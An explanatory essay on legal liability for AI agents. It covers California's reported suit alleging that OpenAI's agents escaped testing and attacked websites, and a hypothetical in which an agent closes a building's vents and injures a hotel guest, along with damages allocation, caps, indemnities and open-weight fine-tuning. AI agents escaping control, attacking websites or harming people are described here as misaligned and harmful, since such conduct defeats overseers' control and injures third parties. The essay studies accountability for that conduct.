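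The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is useful evidence of a continuing danger, but weaker evidence of what the company could have foreseen in July, because the allegation doesn't show how many of the incidents happened before then. The total number of test runs also matters, since 80 failures in a thousand runs would be far worse than 80 in several million. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents, which would excuse the gaps in the figures at this stage.

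As Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports, the state wants four remedies: an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, *disgorgement* (giving up profits), and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the total is

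80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 attacker actions mentioned in the complaint counts, it is $88 million. Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than either sum. None of these remedies is compensation for Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim.

Public nuisance is the less predictable of the two claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was harmful, and they had to pay towards removing the danger. Lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already changed its test environment, leaving much less to abate.

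OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI's steps since July included publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Those steps may reduce the need for an injunction. The argument about other labs helps OpenAI less. It might show that OpenAI was no worse than its peers under a customary standard, but a court following *The T.J. Hooper* could hold that the whole industry had been careless. The argument also suggests that the risk was widely known.

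Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). If machines can't be blamed, the only company left to blame is OpenAI, which trained the models, ran the tests and was supposed to monitor them. In the hotel case, the same reasoning leaves three companies to blame.

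### Who pays the guest's $4 million

Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the hotel. Their shares are $2 million, $1.2 million and $0.8 million. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The guest receives

$2 million + $0.8 million = $2.8 million

and loses the other $1.2 million. Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant owes the guest the whole amount, so the guest can collect $4 million from the developer or the hotel. Whoever pays can then seek *contribution*, a payment from the others for their shares. The rule on contribution determines who ends up bearing the deployer's $1.2 million.

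| | Guest bears | Developer bears | Hotel bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1.2 million | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| Joint: guest collects from the developer | Nothing | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Joint: guest collects from the hotel | Nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Joint: court divides the missing share by fault | Nothing | $2.86 million | $1.14 million |

The hotel has the strongest objection to joint liability, since it could bear half the loss for a fifth of the fault. Dividing the deployer's unpaid share in proportion to fault removes most of that unfairness. Several liability is worse, because it puts the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy on the only person who did nothing wrong. The hotel at least chose the deployer and could have asked for proof of insurance.

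English law generally makes companies jointly liable when they cause the same injury, and so does the EU's Product Liability Directive for businesses liable under it. American states vary. In a negligence case, California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $2.5 million of the guest's loss is economic, the guest recovers all of that and 70% of the other $1.5 million, or $3.55 million. Texas usually holds a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is more than 50%. In Texas, the guest would get $2.8 million if the developer's share were 50%, but could collect the full $4 million from the developer if that share were 51%.

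Under several liability, it would also matter whether a jury could assign fault to the agent. If the agent were 40% at fault, the guest could not collect another $1.6 million, because the agent has no money. AB 316 seems to rule this out in California, because it lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and software is probably neither.

### Caps and indemnities

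Companies often divide these risks in advance. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. Suppose the developer's contract with the deployer limits the developer's liability to $500,000. The cap doesn't bind the guest, who never agreed to it and received nothing in return. Where joint liability applies, the guest can still claim the whole loss from the developer.

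The cap matters between the two companies. Imagine that the deployer is solvent after all and pays the guest $4 million. Without a cap, it could recover $2 million from the developer and $0.8 million from the hotel, and would bear its own $1.2 million. If the cap covers contribution claims, which depends on its wording, the developer pays only $500,000 and the deployer bears

$4 million − $0.5 million − $0.8 million = $2.7 million.

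The deployer is still 30% at fault, but it now bears more than two-thirds of the loss. It may have accepted that in exchange for a lower price, or because the developer offered no other terms.

An *indemnity* goes further than a cap, because one company promises to reimburse the other. If the deployer had promised to cover all the developer's losses from guests' claims, the developer could pay the guest, collect $0.8 million from the hotel, and claim the remaining $3.2 million from the deployer. But if the insolvent deployer paid its creditors five cents on the dollar, the developer would get only $160,000 of that. An indemnity from a small company for a large risk is worth little unless insurance backs it.

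The hotel should also check its contract with the deployer for a cap on the deployer's liability, which could prevent the hotel from recovering much of what it pays the guest, even if the deployer stays in business. At least in England, the hotel can't solve this by capping its own liability in its booking conditions, because a business cannot use consumer terms to limit its liability for negligently injuring someone.

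### Open weights and later training

All these calculations assume that the developer is still involved. A developer that releases the weights for anyone to download usually can't monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. A court judging its fault would have to concentrate on what it did before the release, including its tests, its warnings and the decision to publish. The licence may disclaim liability, but the guest never agreed to its terms.

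Other companies often *fine-tune* open models, which means training them further on their own data. Choi points out that someone who retrains an existing model inherits many of the original developer's choices. Both sets of choices may contribute to an injury, and an investigator can sometimes separate them by running the original and the modified weights in the same simulated conditions. If the original closes the vents in 0.1% of runs and the fine-tuned version does so in 4%, the share of the closures associated with the extra training is

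(4 − 0.1) ÷ 4 = 97.5%.

That would be strong evidence against the company that did the fine-tuning. If both versions closed the vents in 4% of runs, the tendency probably predated the fine-tuning, although that company could still be at fault for not testing for it. Under AB 316, neither the original developer nor a company that "modified" the model can blame the model's autonomy.

The UKJT thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when someone else deliberately misuses its system, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons quote it as adding that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be". This helps the developer of an open model that a criminal retrains for hacking. It is less relevant to the hotel case, where everyone used the system for its ordinary purpose.

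Joint liability could be hard on open-weight developers. If an unknown volunteer did the fine-tuning and can't pay, a developer that was 10% at fault might owe the guest the full $4 million. Some developers would stop releasing weights, including those whose models do far more good than harm. A threshold like the one in Texas would protect a developer with a small share of the fault, but the guest would then bear the volunteer's share. It would be better to require insurance from the company that connects a model to a building's ventilation, because that company can be identified and decides what the model can control.
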